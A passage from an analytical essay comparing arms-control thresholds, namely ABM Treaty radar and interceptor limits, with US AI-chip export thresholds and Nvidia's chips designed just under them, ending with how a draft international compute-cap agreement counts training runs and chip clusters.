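The negotiators did choose a number for large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once. Each side agreed not to deploy one if its mean emitted power in watts, multiplied by its antenna area in square metres, exceeded three million. The figure came from the treaty's allowance for missile-field sites, which included two large radars. The parties had agreed to treat the smaller one as having a product of three million.

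The product is a good measure of how well a radar can search a wide area of sky, but a poorer measure of how well it can track an object it has already found, because a larger antenna or a shorter wavelength also concentrates the beam. In the standard radar equation, the strength of the echo relative to the noise grows with power times the square of the antenna area, divided by the square of the wavelength. The range grows with the fourth root of that ratio. The table applies the equation to four imaginary radars that are otherwise identical.

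| Mean power | Antenna area | Wavelength | Product | Tracking range compared with the first radar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30,000 watts | 100 square metres | standard | 3 million | 1.00 |
| 15,000 watts | 200 square metres | standard | 3 million | 1.19 |
| 15,000 watts | 200 square metres | half | 3 million | 1.68 |
| 40,000 watts | 100 square metres | standard | 4 million | 1.07 |

The last radar exceeds the limit by a third but can track only 7 per cent further than the first. The third radar is within the limit and can track 68 per cent further than the first. A real designer would gain less from a shorter wavelength, since short wavelengths suffer more from rain and need more antenna elements, but the limit does not account for wavelength. The power-aperture product is also hard to check from outside, because a satellite can photograph the antenna but analysts have to estimate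 the power.

The three-million limit also exempted radars for tracking objects in space or verifying arms agreements, and early-warning radars on the edge of the country that faced outward. A single large radar can do several of these jobs and also help guide interceptors, so the parties still had to argue about the purpose of any radar above the limit.

In 1973 the United States began building a phased-array radar on Shemya Island, at the western end of the Aleutians. In 1975 the Soviets suggested that it was an ABM radar in a place where the treaty prohibited one. The Americans answered that it was for verification, space tracking and early warning, and believed this had settled the matter.

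A Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia caused a much worse dispute. Its size and position were never in doubt, but the two sides disagreed about its purpose. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space, and the exemption for such radars gave it a legal argument for years. The United States considered it an early-warning radar built illegally far inside the country. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, a 1988 meeting in Geneva broke up after the Soviets refused to dismantle the radar. The United States declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until they did. In 1989 Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted that the radar violated the treaty.

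### Graybeal's two claims

Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in September 1979 that clear and mutually agreed definitions were essential, and that the parties had to agree on what they were limiting and how far. But he also thought a treaty could be too specific. He said that putting numbers on "tested in an ABM mode" could invite the other side to "design around the limitations", whereas general language often made it easier to challenge what the other side was doing.

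The two claims are compatible if definitions settle which objects a rule covers and general wording describes what the parties may not do with them. If the treaty had contained the Foster Box figures, the Soviet Union could have tested the SA-5 as often as it liked against targets moving at 1.9 kilometres per second, at altitudes of up to 39 kilometres. The United States would have had no grounds for complaint, even if the tests were clearly leading towards a missile defence.

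Graybeal's other example turned out less well. He thought the negotiators had been wise not to define "deliberate concealment measures" too precisely, especially for telemetry, and expected this to help the United States challenge the Soviets. But the SALT II dispute over encrypted telemetry ended in deadlock in the 1980s. The general wording had let the United States complain, but neither government could tell from it what would count as compliance.

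General wording also applies to the government that wanted it. The United States used prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet to protect work on its Minuteman silos from the weather. The Soviets complained that the shelters were deliberate concealment, which Graybeal considered their only legitimate complaint. The United States denied the charge, but cut the shelters' size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979.

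General wording worked for the SA-5 radar and the shelters because the accused government in each case could change its behaviour without losing much. A government that has built a whole class of missiles is unlikely to give them up over a disputed phrase, so a limit on something that valuable needs a number or an agreed list before anyone builds it. Graybeal's preference for general wording makes most sense for rules about testing, where a government can stop early and a commission can add detail after each dispute, as it did in 1978.

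### The 1997 demarcation agreements

By the 1990s the United States itself wanted exact numbers. Iraq had fired dozens of short-range Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991, and American Patriot air-defence missiles had limited success against them. The Army was developing a more capable system, Theater High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), to stop such missiles. The ABM Treaty allowed theatre defences but forbade giving them the ability to stop strategic missiles, a term it did not define either.

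The best available definition of a strategic missile came from the Interim Agreement, which had counted an old Soviet submarine missile with a range of 1,400 kilometres. The Congressional Research Service points out that China had since built a theatre missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres. By the Interim Agreement's standard, a defence against that missile would have been an ABM system.

In late 1993 the United States proposed that an interceptor should count as an ABM weapon only if tests had shown it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometres per second. The Chinese missile reached about that speed, and modern strategic missiles reached at least 7. Russia wanted to judge systems by what they could do, even if untested, and to limit the interceptor's own speed to 3 kilometres per second. That limit would have allowed THAAD, at about 2.8, but not the Navy's planned interceptors,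 at 4 to 4.8.

After more than three years of bargaining, the governments signed the Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997) and *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) on 26 September 1997. The table summarises both.

| Interceptor | Limits on test targets | Legal position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 3 km per second | 5 km per second and a range of 3,500 km | Automatically outside the ABM Treaty's limits if tests respect the target limits |
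| Above 3 km per second | the same | Each government judges its own system under the older general wording |
| Based in space, at any speed | none needed | Forbidden |

A government was therefore guaranteed that a system below the 3-kilometre figure was legal. A system above it was not automatically banned, but was still subject to the 1978 definition of "tested in an ABM mode". The drafters used a number only where both sides could accept its consequences, and relied on the general phrase for the rest.

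They also specified that the parties would measure speed relative to the ground. The Earth's rotation carries a launcher at the equator eastward at about 0.46 kilometres per second, so without this rule a party could have argued that a THAAD interceptor fired east from there was travelling at almost 3.3 kilometres per second.

THAAD was already the most mature of the advanced American systems when Russia proposed the limit of 3 kilometres per second, so it was not designed to fit that limit. The United States could accept the figure because THAAD was slower, much as the SS-19 had set the limit for light missiles. Five of the six main American programmes were under the limit. The sixth, the Navy's, was expected to fly at just under 4.5 kilometres per second, and the United States declared that it had no plans for sea-based interceptors faster than 4.5 kilometres per second.

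The line still left later designers some leeway. The American fact sheet *First Agreed Statement of September 26, 1997, Relating to the ABM Treaty* (1997) defines slower systems by their "maximum demonstrated velocities", so an interceptor that could fly at 3.5 kilometres per second but had never exceeded 3 in a test would have counted as slow. The agreements also set no limit on sensors in space, which can help an interceptor by finding its target earlier. Russia had asked for such a limit, and the United States refused.

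### Why the agreements never took effect

Some supporters of arms control thought the agreements allowed too much. Lisbeth Gronlund, George Lewis, Theodore Postol and David Wright had argued in 1994 that an interceptor able to stop a target at 5 kilometres per second would not suddenly fail against one at 7. A simple calculation supports them. If a radar detects a warhead 500 kilometres away, the defenders have 100 seconds at the lower speed and 71 at the higher before it arrives. The shorter time makes interception harder and shrinks the area a battery can protect, but does not eliminate it.

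These critics also disliked the second agreement's principle that theatre defences must not pose a "realistic threat" to the other side's strategic forces. The original treaty forbade giving even one theatre interceptor the ability to stop a strategic missile. The new principle seemed to allow many such interceptors, as long as they could not stop enough missiles to undermine deterrence.

Many Republicans in Congress thought the agreements allowed too little. They feared that officials would "dumb down" American systems to avoid arguments with Russia, and that the promised consultations would give Russia an informal veto. The Clinton administration denied this, and some of the criticism rested on the mistaken belief that 3 kilometres per second was a ceiling. But the fear that officials would hold back was reasonable, because a government that takes general wording seriously may well restrict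 its systems more than the text requires. Other opponents did not want to preserve the ABM Treaty.

Opponents were able to block the agreements because both statements could enter into force only together with a memorandum that made Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan the Soviet Union's successors under the treaty. The administration at first maintained that the memorandum did not need the Senate's approval, but the Senate forced it to accept that it did by attaching a condition to an unrelated treaty on conventional forces. Clinton then promised to submit all the agreements once the Russian parliament had approved START II. The parliament did so in April 2000, but Clinton left office without submitting them.

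By then the United States was planning to defend its whole territory against long-range missiles, which the treaty banned however theatre defence was defined. Woolf (2001) reports in *National Missile Defense* that the Clinton administration tried to persuade Russia to change the treaty and that Russia refused. The United States withdrew from the treaty in June 2002, under George W. Bush.

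## AI chips designed to United States export thresholds

Negotiating a single speed limit for the ABM agreements took years because both governments had to accept it. But the Bureau of Industry and Security sets the thresholds for American chip exports on its own and can change them within weeks. It began setting them in October 2022, and after each of its first two rules, Nvidia released chips for China that fell just outside the new thresholds.

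### October 2022: two conditions at once

The first rule, as the Bureau of Industry and Security published it, required a licence to export a chip to China only if the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more and also scored 4,800 or more on an early version of total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The Bureau would review most applications with a presumption of denial.

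The speed of the link between chips matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and those chips constantly pass results to each other. Nvidia reduced the link speed without changing the speed of the chip's arithmetic. The table uses Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | Processing score | Link to other chips | Licence needed for China in 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
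| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | no |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 GB/s | yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 GB/s | no |

Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, a designer could choose which one to fail. The A100 was only 4 per cent over the processing threshold, so a small cut in processing power would also have exempted it. The H100 would have had to lose 70 per cent of its processing power. Cutting its link speed by 56 per cent instead reduced performance less, and did not slow jobs that fit on one chip.

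The rule also covered any chip that was "programmable to have" the faster link, so Nvidia could not comply by selling an A100 with a software lock that the customer could remove. Nvidia said the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit. The London treaty of 1930 had no such wording, and classified the Mogami by the guns she carried.

Software partly made up for the slower link. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks, about 15 per cent, to move data. That is still a significant loss, but much smaller than losing 70 per cent of the arithmetic capacity.

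### October 2023: performance density

The Bureau revised the rule a year later because chips below the 2022 thresholds were still useful for training, according to its explanation in Export Compliance Daily, a trade newsletter. The Bureau dropped the link condition and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. The new thresholds for chips meant for data centres are as follows.

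| TPP | Density at which a licence is needed |
| --- | --- |
| below 1,600 | none |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 4,800 or more | any |

The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the density threshold was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones of the same total power. If a manufacturer split the H100's design into four chips, each would have a TPP of 3,956, which is below 4,800. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so the density would stay at 19.4 and all four would need a licence. The density threshold would no longer apply if the design were split into ten chips, each with a TPP of 1,582, though a buyer would then have ten times as many chips to connect.

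The density threshold also limits how much performance a designer can gain by making a chip larger. A chip with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 avoids the controls only if its density is below 1.6, which requires at least 1,500 square millimetres of silicon at a TPP of 2,400. Standard lithography machines cannot print a single piece much larger than 850 square millimetres. Two 800-square-millimetre pieces in one package would allow a TPP of just under 2,560, about 7 per cent above 2,400, but would use twice as much silicon as a single piece. The practical ceiling for an unlicensed data-centre chip was therefore close to 2,400.

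*BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* describes a separate allowance for chips "not designed or marketed" for data centres, which needed a licence only at a TPP of 4,800 or more. This allowance combined a numerical threshold with a judgement about purpose, somewhat like the ABM Treaty's exemption for radars that track objects in space.

Some companies had asked the Bureau of Industry and Security for longer delays before rules took effect. The Bureau replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts. The gap in the rule had already given them about a year to stockpile the A800. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that China's largest internet companies had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and the revised rule could not affect any that had already arrived.

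### The H20 and its relatives

Nvidia's main answer to the 2023 rule was the H20. Its published rate is 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives:

148 × 16 = 2,368

At 8 bits the rate is 296 trillion, and 296 × 8 gives the same result, so neither format produces a higher score. The TPP is 1.3 per cent below 2,400. The H20 uses the same silicon design as the H100, with an area of about 814 square millimetres:

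2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.91

That density is below 3.2, so the H20 needed no licence. The area estimate does not have to be exact, because any area above 740 square millimetres would keep the density under 3.2. Nvidia had disabled most of the chip's arithmetic capacity, but the disabled silicon still counted as area and so lowered the density.

Three other chips that Nvidia made for China in this period are just as close to a threshold, based on figures calculated from their specifications.

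| Chip | TPP | Density | Nearest threshold | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 | 1.3 per cent |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.14 | density of 3.2 | 1.9 per cent |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 | 3.5 per cent |
| RTX 4090 D, a gaming card | 4,708 | 7.7 | TPP of 4,800 | 1.9 per cent |

Four chip designs each fall within 4 per cent of a different threshold, which is hard to explain unless they were designed to the limit. Their margins are much smaller than the Pensacola's 9 per cent because a chip company can disable circuits after it knows how the silicon performs.

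Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a threshold in a way that enabled AI, she would "control it the very next day." Nvidia could export the H20 to China without a licence until April 2025.

### What the H20 kept

The H20 could do 15 per cent as much arithmetic per second as the H100, but Nvidia gave it more memory (96 gigabytes against 80) and made that memory faster (4,000 GB/s against 3,350). Nvidia also restored the link between chips to 900 GB/s, because the rule no longer counted link speed. The rules had never counted memory, since the 2022 text measured the data a chip exchanged with other chips "other than volatile memories". This exclusion had much the same effect as leaving fuel out of a cruiser's displacement.

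Memory speed often determines how fast a chip can run a trained model. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each occupies 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read that much data 57 times a second and the H100 48 times, so a single user gets text faster from the H20, even though it is a weaker relative of the restricted H100.

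A chip serving several users can read the parameters once for all of them, but it has to do the arithmetic separately for each user. The arithmetic takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion per token. The table compares the two chips at their peak rates.

| Users served at once | H20, tokens per second in total | H100, tokens per second in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 57 | 48 |
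| 32 | 1,829 | 1,531 |
| 128 | 2,114 | 6,126 |

The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 users, and the H100 overtakes it at about 44. But each chip must also store a record of every conversation. With the model loaded, the H20 has 26 gigabytes left and the H100 has 10. If each conversation takes one gigabyte, or several thousand words for a model of this size, the H100 can serve only ten users and produces about 420 tokens a second, while the H20 can serve 26 and produces about 1,080. Operators can narrow this gap by spreading a model over several chips, so this is one of the H20's better cases.

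Training a model from scratch, by contrast, depends mainly on arithmetic speed. A developer needs 6.7 H20s to match the peak rate of one H100. The 2023 thresholds therefore restricted training much more than the use of trained models.

In December 2024 the Bureau restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked type that the H20 uses, but only when sold separately. For the next four months, a Chinese company needed a licence to buy the memory by itself, but not to buy an H20 with 96 gigabytes of it attached.

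### Counting memory bandwidth

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's filing with the securities regulator, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments.

The government imposed this licence requirement by letter to the companies, without publishing a rule. The Financial Times reported the figures, which Intel had described to its Chinese customers. A chip needed a licence if its memory bandwidth reached 1,400 GB/s, the bandwidth of its other connections reached 1,100 GB/s, or the two together reached 1,700 GB/s. To avoid the requirement, a designer had to stay below all three limits.

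Nvidia designed a chip to the limit within months. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the company was preparing the RTX 6000D, a server chip with a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, 0.14 per cent below the limit. It used ordinary graphics-card memory. A standard connection to the rest of the server adds about 128 GB/s, for a total of 1,526 GB/s, so the chip also met the limit on combined bandwidth. But this time the design gave up a lot of speed. At 1,398 GB/s the chip could read a 70-gigabyte model only 20 times a second, about a third of the H20's rate.

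In July 2025 the US government reversed its position on the H20 and promised to grant export licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 per cent of the revenue from H20 sales to China. By then Chinese officials were discouraging purchases. They questioned Nvidia about alleged security weaknesses in the H20, and in September, according to the Financial Times, told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying the RTX 6000D. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

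Nvidia was also developing the B30A, which was to have half the computing power of its best chip, the B300, with one piece of silicon instead of two. The B300 performs roughly 15,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits. At half that rate, the B30A would have a TPP of about 30,000, more than six times the threshold of 4,800. Nvidia was relying on a licence rather than designing the chip to fit a published limit, after President Trump had said he might allow a version of the newest chips with 30 to 50 per cent less performance. That reduction would have been a weak restriction, because customers could connect two B30As instead of buying a B300. The White House blocked the sale in November 2025.

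### The January 2026 rule

Trump instead announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, and AMD the MI325X, in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds, as JD Supra recounts. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 but faster and larger memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law on 15 January. Companies still need a licence, but officials now judge each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. They apply a presumption of denial to chips above either limit.

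| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s |
| H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 GB/s |
| MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 GB/s |
| Ceiling for case-by-case review | 21,000 | 6,500 GB/s |

The ceiling is 0.4 per cent above the MI325X's performance, and the B30A would have exceeded it. Here the regulator fitted the ceiling to an existing product, as the drafters of SALT II had fitted the limit on light missiles to the SS-19.

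The rule discourages companies from designing chips specially for China. Over a product's life, its shipments to China, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States. If Nvidia sold a chip only in China, the allowance for that chip would be zero. The product must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and the applicant must explain any changes to the product's specifications since launch.

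An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment before it leaves the country. The laboratory cannot have a financial interest in the buyer or seller, and it checks memory capacity and link bandwidth as well as the two quantities that the thresholds limit. These tests would expose a chip more powerful than declared, whereas foreign governments could not test Japanese cruisers this way.

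The rule also defines memory bandwidth carefully, so that any connection to memory must count as either memory bandwidth or link bandwidth. But it requires companies only to declare link bandwidth, not to limit it, so a designer could in principle attach extra memory through the link. The restriction to products already on sale makes this workaround much less useful than it would have been in 2023.

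The testing requirement also lets the government collect the 25 per cent. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States for testing before sending them to China. At the same time, the government introduced a tariff on chip imports that uses the "same performance thresholds" (Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026)).

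### Chips that China did not want to import

At first, licences led to few deliveries. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* describes Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, pressing his staff to approve sales faster. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that more Chinese companies had approval to buy in July 2026, but that deliveries were still negligible.

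The delay was now largely on the Chinese side. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing let the first H200s through to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company is thought to have American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

Nvidia's licensed sales then reached $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, before the company stopped shipping. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast.

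AsiaOne also carries a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, while several internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. An H200 usually costs around $30,000, so the quarter's $2.4 billion in revenue would pay for about 80,000 chips, which fits the reported deliveries to internet companies much better. Nvidia may have recorded other sales elsewhere, or the Hong Kong figure may be too high.

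The Chinese government says it wants to depend less on American technology, even though Chinese companies are short of computing power. It is now restricting a chip that the United States government allows companies to sell to China, which reverses the usual problem with export limits.

### Renting instead of importing

Up to this point, the thresholds applied to chips that crossed a border. A Chinese company could lawfully rent the same chips in a data centre in another country. The Bureau had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains.

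The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed this gap on 19 November. Companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to firms with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provide this service have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue.

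The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 758 H200s at 15,824 each. The limit covers a single data centre or several linked ones, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sharing resources, balancing work and replicating data as a unified whole. The count therefore depends on how an operator arranges its network. Ten unconnected sites with 750 H200s each, 7,500 in total, would stay below the threshold, although slow connections between the sites would make it hard to train one large model on all of them. The law firm advises operators to consider whether to separate the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest, and suggests that companies consider commenting to the Bureau on the threshold and on how the rule adds sites together.

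The threshold is measured in TPP, so it again leaves out memory. The 758 H200s have the same TPP as 758 H100s but 43 per cent more memory bandwidth. Chips below the 2023 thresholds, such as the H20, do not appear to count. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, so officials will have to judge what a customer is doing with the chips as well as how many it uses.

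The rule now also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that someone will pass them on to China. It makes an exception for American companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the whole rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on shipping. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

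### Did the revised thresholds work?

Defenders of the controls argue that the 2023 revision largely ended lawful circumvention and left smuggling as the main problem. For training, the difference in the chips' computing power supports this argument, since the H800 had all of the H100's arithmetic and the H20 had 15 per cent of it. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Buyers would probably not pay smugglers' prices if the legal chips were just as good.

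The claim is too broad if it covers all uses of AI. The H20 was an excellent chip for running models, and Chinese companies could buy it freely for more than a year. They could also rent H100s abroad until last month. The rules allowed both, so better enforcement against smugglers would not have affected either.

Ritwik Gupta, Leah Walker and Andrew Reddie took the opposite view in *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), whose subtitle refers to the "futility" of hardware-centred export controls. Their main example was Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, a language model they concluded was powered by H20s. They argued that better software and model design were eroding the advantage the controls were meant to protect.

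Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large, which uses 52 billion parameters for each token, on 7 trillion tokens. By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. If the chips reach 40 per cent of their peak rate, that training would take 43 days on 10,000 H20s and a little over six on 10,000 H100s. So the threshold certainly doesn't prevent a large company from training such a model, but a company using H20s would pay for nearly seven times as many chip-hours, and for the electricity and buildings to go with them.

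DeepSeek's V3, which appeared a month after *Whack-a-Chip*, seemed to confirm the argument about software. But DeepSeek had trained it on H800s, which the faulty 2022 rule had allowed. Earlier that year, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money, which suggests that thresholds were not futile.

Events since 2024 have made it harder to tell whether American thresholds work. The American government closed the gap that the H20 had used, which weakened one part of the argument that thresholds are futile, and the RTX 6000D that followed was a poor substitute. Eight months after closing the gap, the government offered China a chip with 6.7 times the H20's arithmetic performance, but Beijing kept most of those chips out. Chinese import policy is therefore causing part of China's shortage of computing power in late 2026,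 so the shortage is weak evidence that the thresholds work. Strong Chinese models don't show that the thresholds failed either, because their developers may have used stockpiled H800s, licensed H200s, smuggled chips, rented ones or Chinese-made ones.

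## What the precedents imply for chips under a compute cap

The United States can rewrite its export thresholds whenever it finds a gap, as it has done several times since 2022. The parties to a treaty would have to negotiate each repair, so they would depend more on getting the definitions right at the start. The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in 2025 is detailed enough to compare with the naval and missile treaties. Scher and colleagues offer its numbers as guesses for governments to revise, and leave several definitions to unwritten annexes.

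### What the draft counts

Developers planning a training run between the draft's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and its ban at 10^24 FLOP would have to report it in advance and wait for approval. The draft sets a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that already exist when the agreement takes effect. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many had released the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No government could recall those copies, so Scher and colleagues chose to limit how much anyone may change them.

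The counting rule uses the higher of two totals: the number of operations in the format the developer uses, or the equivalent number at 16 bits. If equivalence follows bit length, as in the TPP formula, 10^22 operations at 8 bits are equivalent to 5 × 10^21 at 16 bits. The rule would then count all 10^22, so a developer would gain no extra allowance by using shorter numbers.

The draft defines a training run as any process that adjusts a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards). This removes most of the ambiguity in "training compute". But unlike the European Union's AI Act, the definition leaves out the computation used to produce artificial training data.

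The limits apply to each run, and the definitions do not specify whether successive runs on one model are counted together. A compute treaty would need a baseline for each model, just as SALT II measured every later version of a missile against the 1979 version.

The draft requires any "covered chip cluster" to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. A cluster is covered if it exceeds 16 H100s in either computing capacity (a combined TPP above 253,184) or memory (more than 1,280 gigabytes). Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if their owner has networked them to work together. The last criterion has no numerical threshold and would cover arrangements that a purely numerical test might miss.

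Past treaties suggest that many owners would keep exactly 16 chips. Nvidia sells H100s in servers of eight, so two servers are just within the limit, while the draft lists three in the same building as an example of a covered cluster. An owner who stops at two servers has complied, and inspectors should not treat that as suspicious. The draft forbids governments to break up larger clusters to escape monitoring, but enforcing that ban requires judging why someone moved the chips.

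### Counting memory as well as arithmetic

The draft limits memory, which the American thresholds did not cover when Nvidia designed the H20. The table uses published specifications to show how many chips of one kind an owner could keep together without monitoring. The figures for Huawei's chip are approximate.

| Chip | TPP | Memory in gigabytes | Most chips allowed by TPP | Most chips allowed by memory |
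| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 80 | 16 | 16 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 96 | 106 | 13 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 141 | 16 | 9 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 256 | 12 | 5 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,500 | 128 | 20 | 10 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 D, a gaming card | 4,708 | 24 | 53 | 53 |

For the H20, the two calculations are:

253,184 ÷ 2,368 ≈ 106.9

1,280 ÷ 96 ≈ 13.3

If the draft counted only TPP, an owner could link 106 H20s, which have about 10,200 gigabytes of memory in total, eight times as much as 16 H100s. The memory clause lowers the limit to 13 H20s, which together do about as much arithmetic as two H100s. The clause also happens to limit memory bandwidth, which the draft does not count. Thirteen H20s can read 52,000 gigabytes per second in total, slightly less than the 53,600 that 16 H100s can read.

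Scher and colleagues added the memory limit mainly to stop developers from spreading a forbidden training run over many small sites. Some distributed training methods keep a complete copy of the model at each site, so limiting memory per site also limits the size of the model.

The clause affects chips very unevenly, however. An owner of MI325Xs could keep only five, which together can do as much arithmetic as 6.6 H100s, while an owner of older H100s could keep all 16. For every data-centre chip in the table except the H100, memory is the tighter limit. A company that wanted to sell chips for unmonitored use would therefore have a reason to cut memory and keep arithmetic, the opposite of what Nvidia did with the H20. Counting memory as well as arithmetic reduces what a designer can gain, but the designer can still adjust the balance between them.

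"Accelerator memory" also needs a definition. The careful definition of memory bandwidth in the American rule of January 2026 could serve as a model.

### How long sixteen chips would need

At half of their peak rate, 16 H100s perform about 7.9 × 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in:

10^22 ÷ (7.9 × 10^15) ≈ 1.26 million seconds, or about 15 days

A run of 10^24 FLOP would take a hundred times as long, or about four years, which is the delay the cluster limit relies on. Scher and colleagues give shorter times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 performs twice as fast.

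Some newer chips also work with 4-bit numbers. The table applies the same calculation to any cluster exactly at the TPP limit in the format it uses, again assuming it runs at half its peak rate.

| Length of the numbers | Peak operations per second | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 bits | 1.6 × 10^16 | 15 days | 4 years |
| 8 bits | 3.2 × 10^16 | 7 days | 2 years |
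| 4 bits | 6.3 × 10^16 | 4 days | 1 year |

The times differ because the draft's two units treat precision differently. TPP multiplies each operation by its bit length, while the training limits count every operation equally, whatever its bit length. The difference matters less than it appears to in the table, since a 4-bit operation contributes less to training than a 16-bit one. But if governments want the cluster limit to guarantee a delay of four years, they will have to specify the number format.

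### The thresholds in other proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI and finds that only four set numerical thresholds. The table lists those four, converts their limits on cluster speed into numbers of H100s, and shows how long the largest unregulated cluster, running at its peak rate, would take to reach the training threshold for licensing or monitoring.

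| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring above | Largest unregulated cluster | Time for that cluster to reach the licensing or monitoring threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s | 7 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none set | none set | not applicable |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | about 100 H100s | 3.2 years |
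| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | about 1,000 H100s | 116 days |

The amounts of training compute at which the four proposed bans start differ by up to a factor of a thousand. Only the draft by Scher and colleagues would make DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, illegal. Their draft also sets the lowest size limit for unmonitored clusters, but its training thresholds are so low that even 16 chips are fast relative to them.

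Scientists cannot determine which of these numbers is right. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, and they chose a low limit because they consider setting it too high far worse than setting it too low. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes an earlier dispute of this kind. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each government based its figure on how much uncertainty it was willing to accept, not on seismology. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

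### Hardware that can change its role

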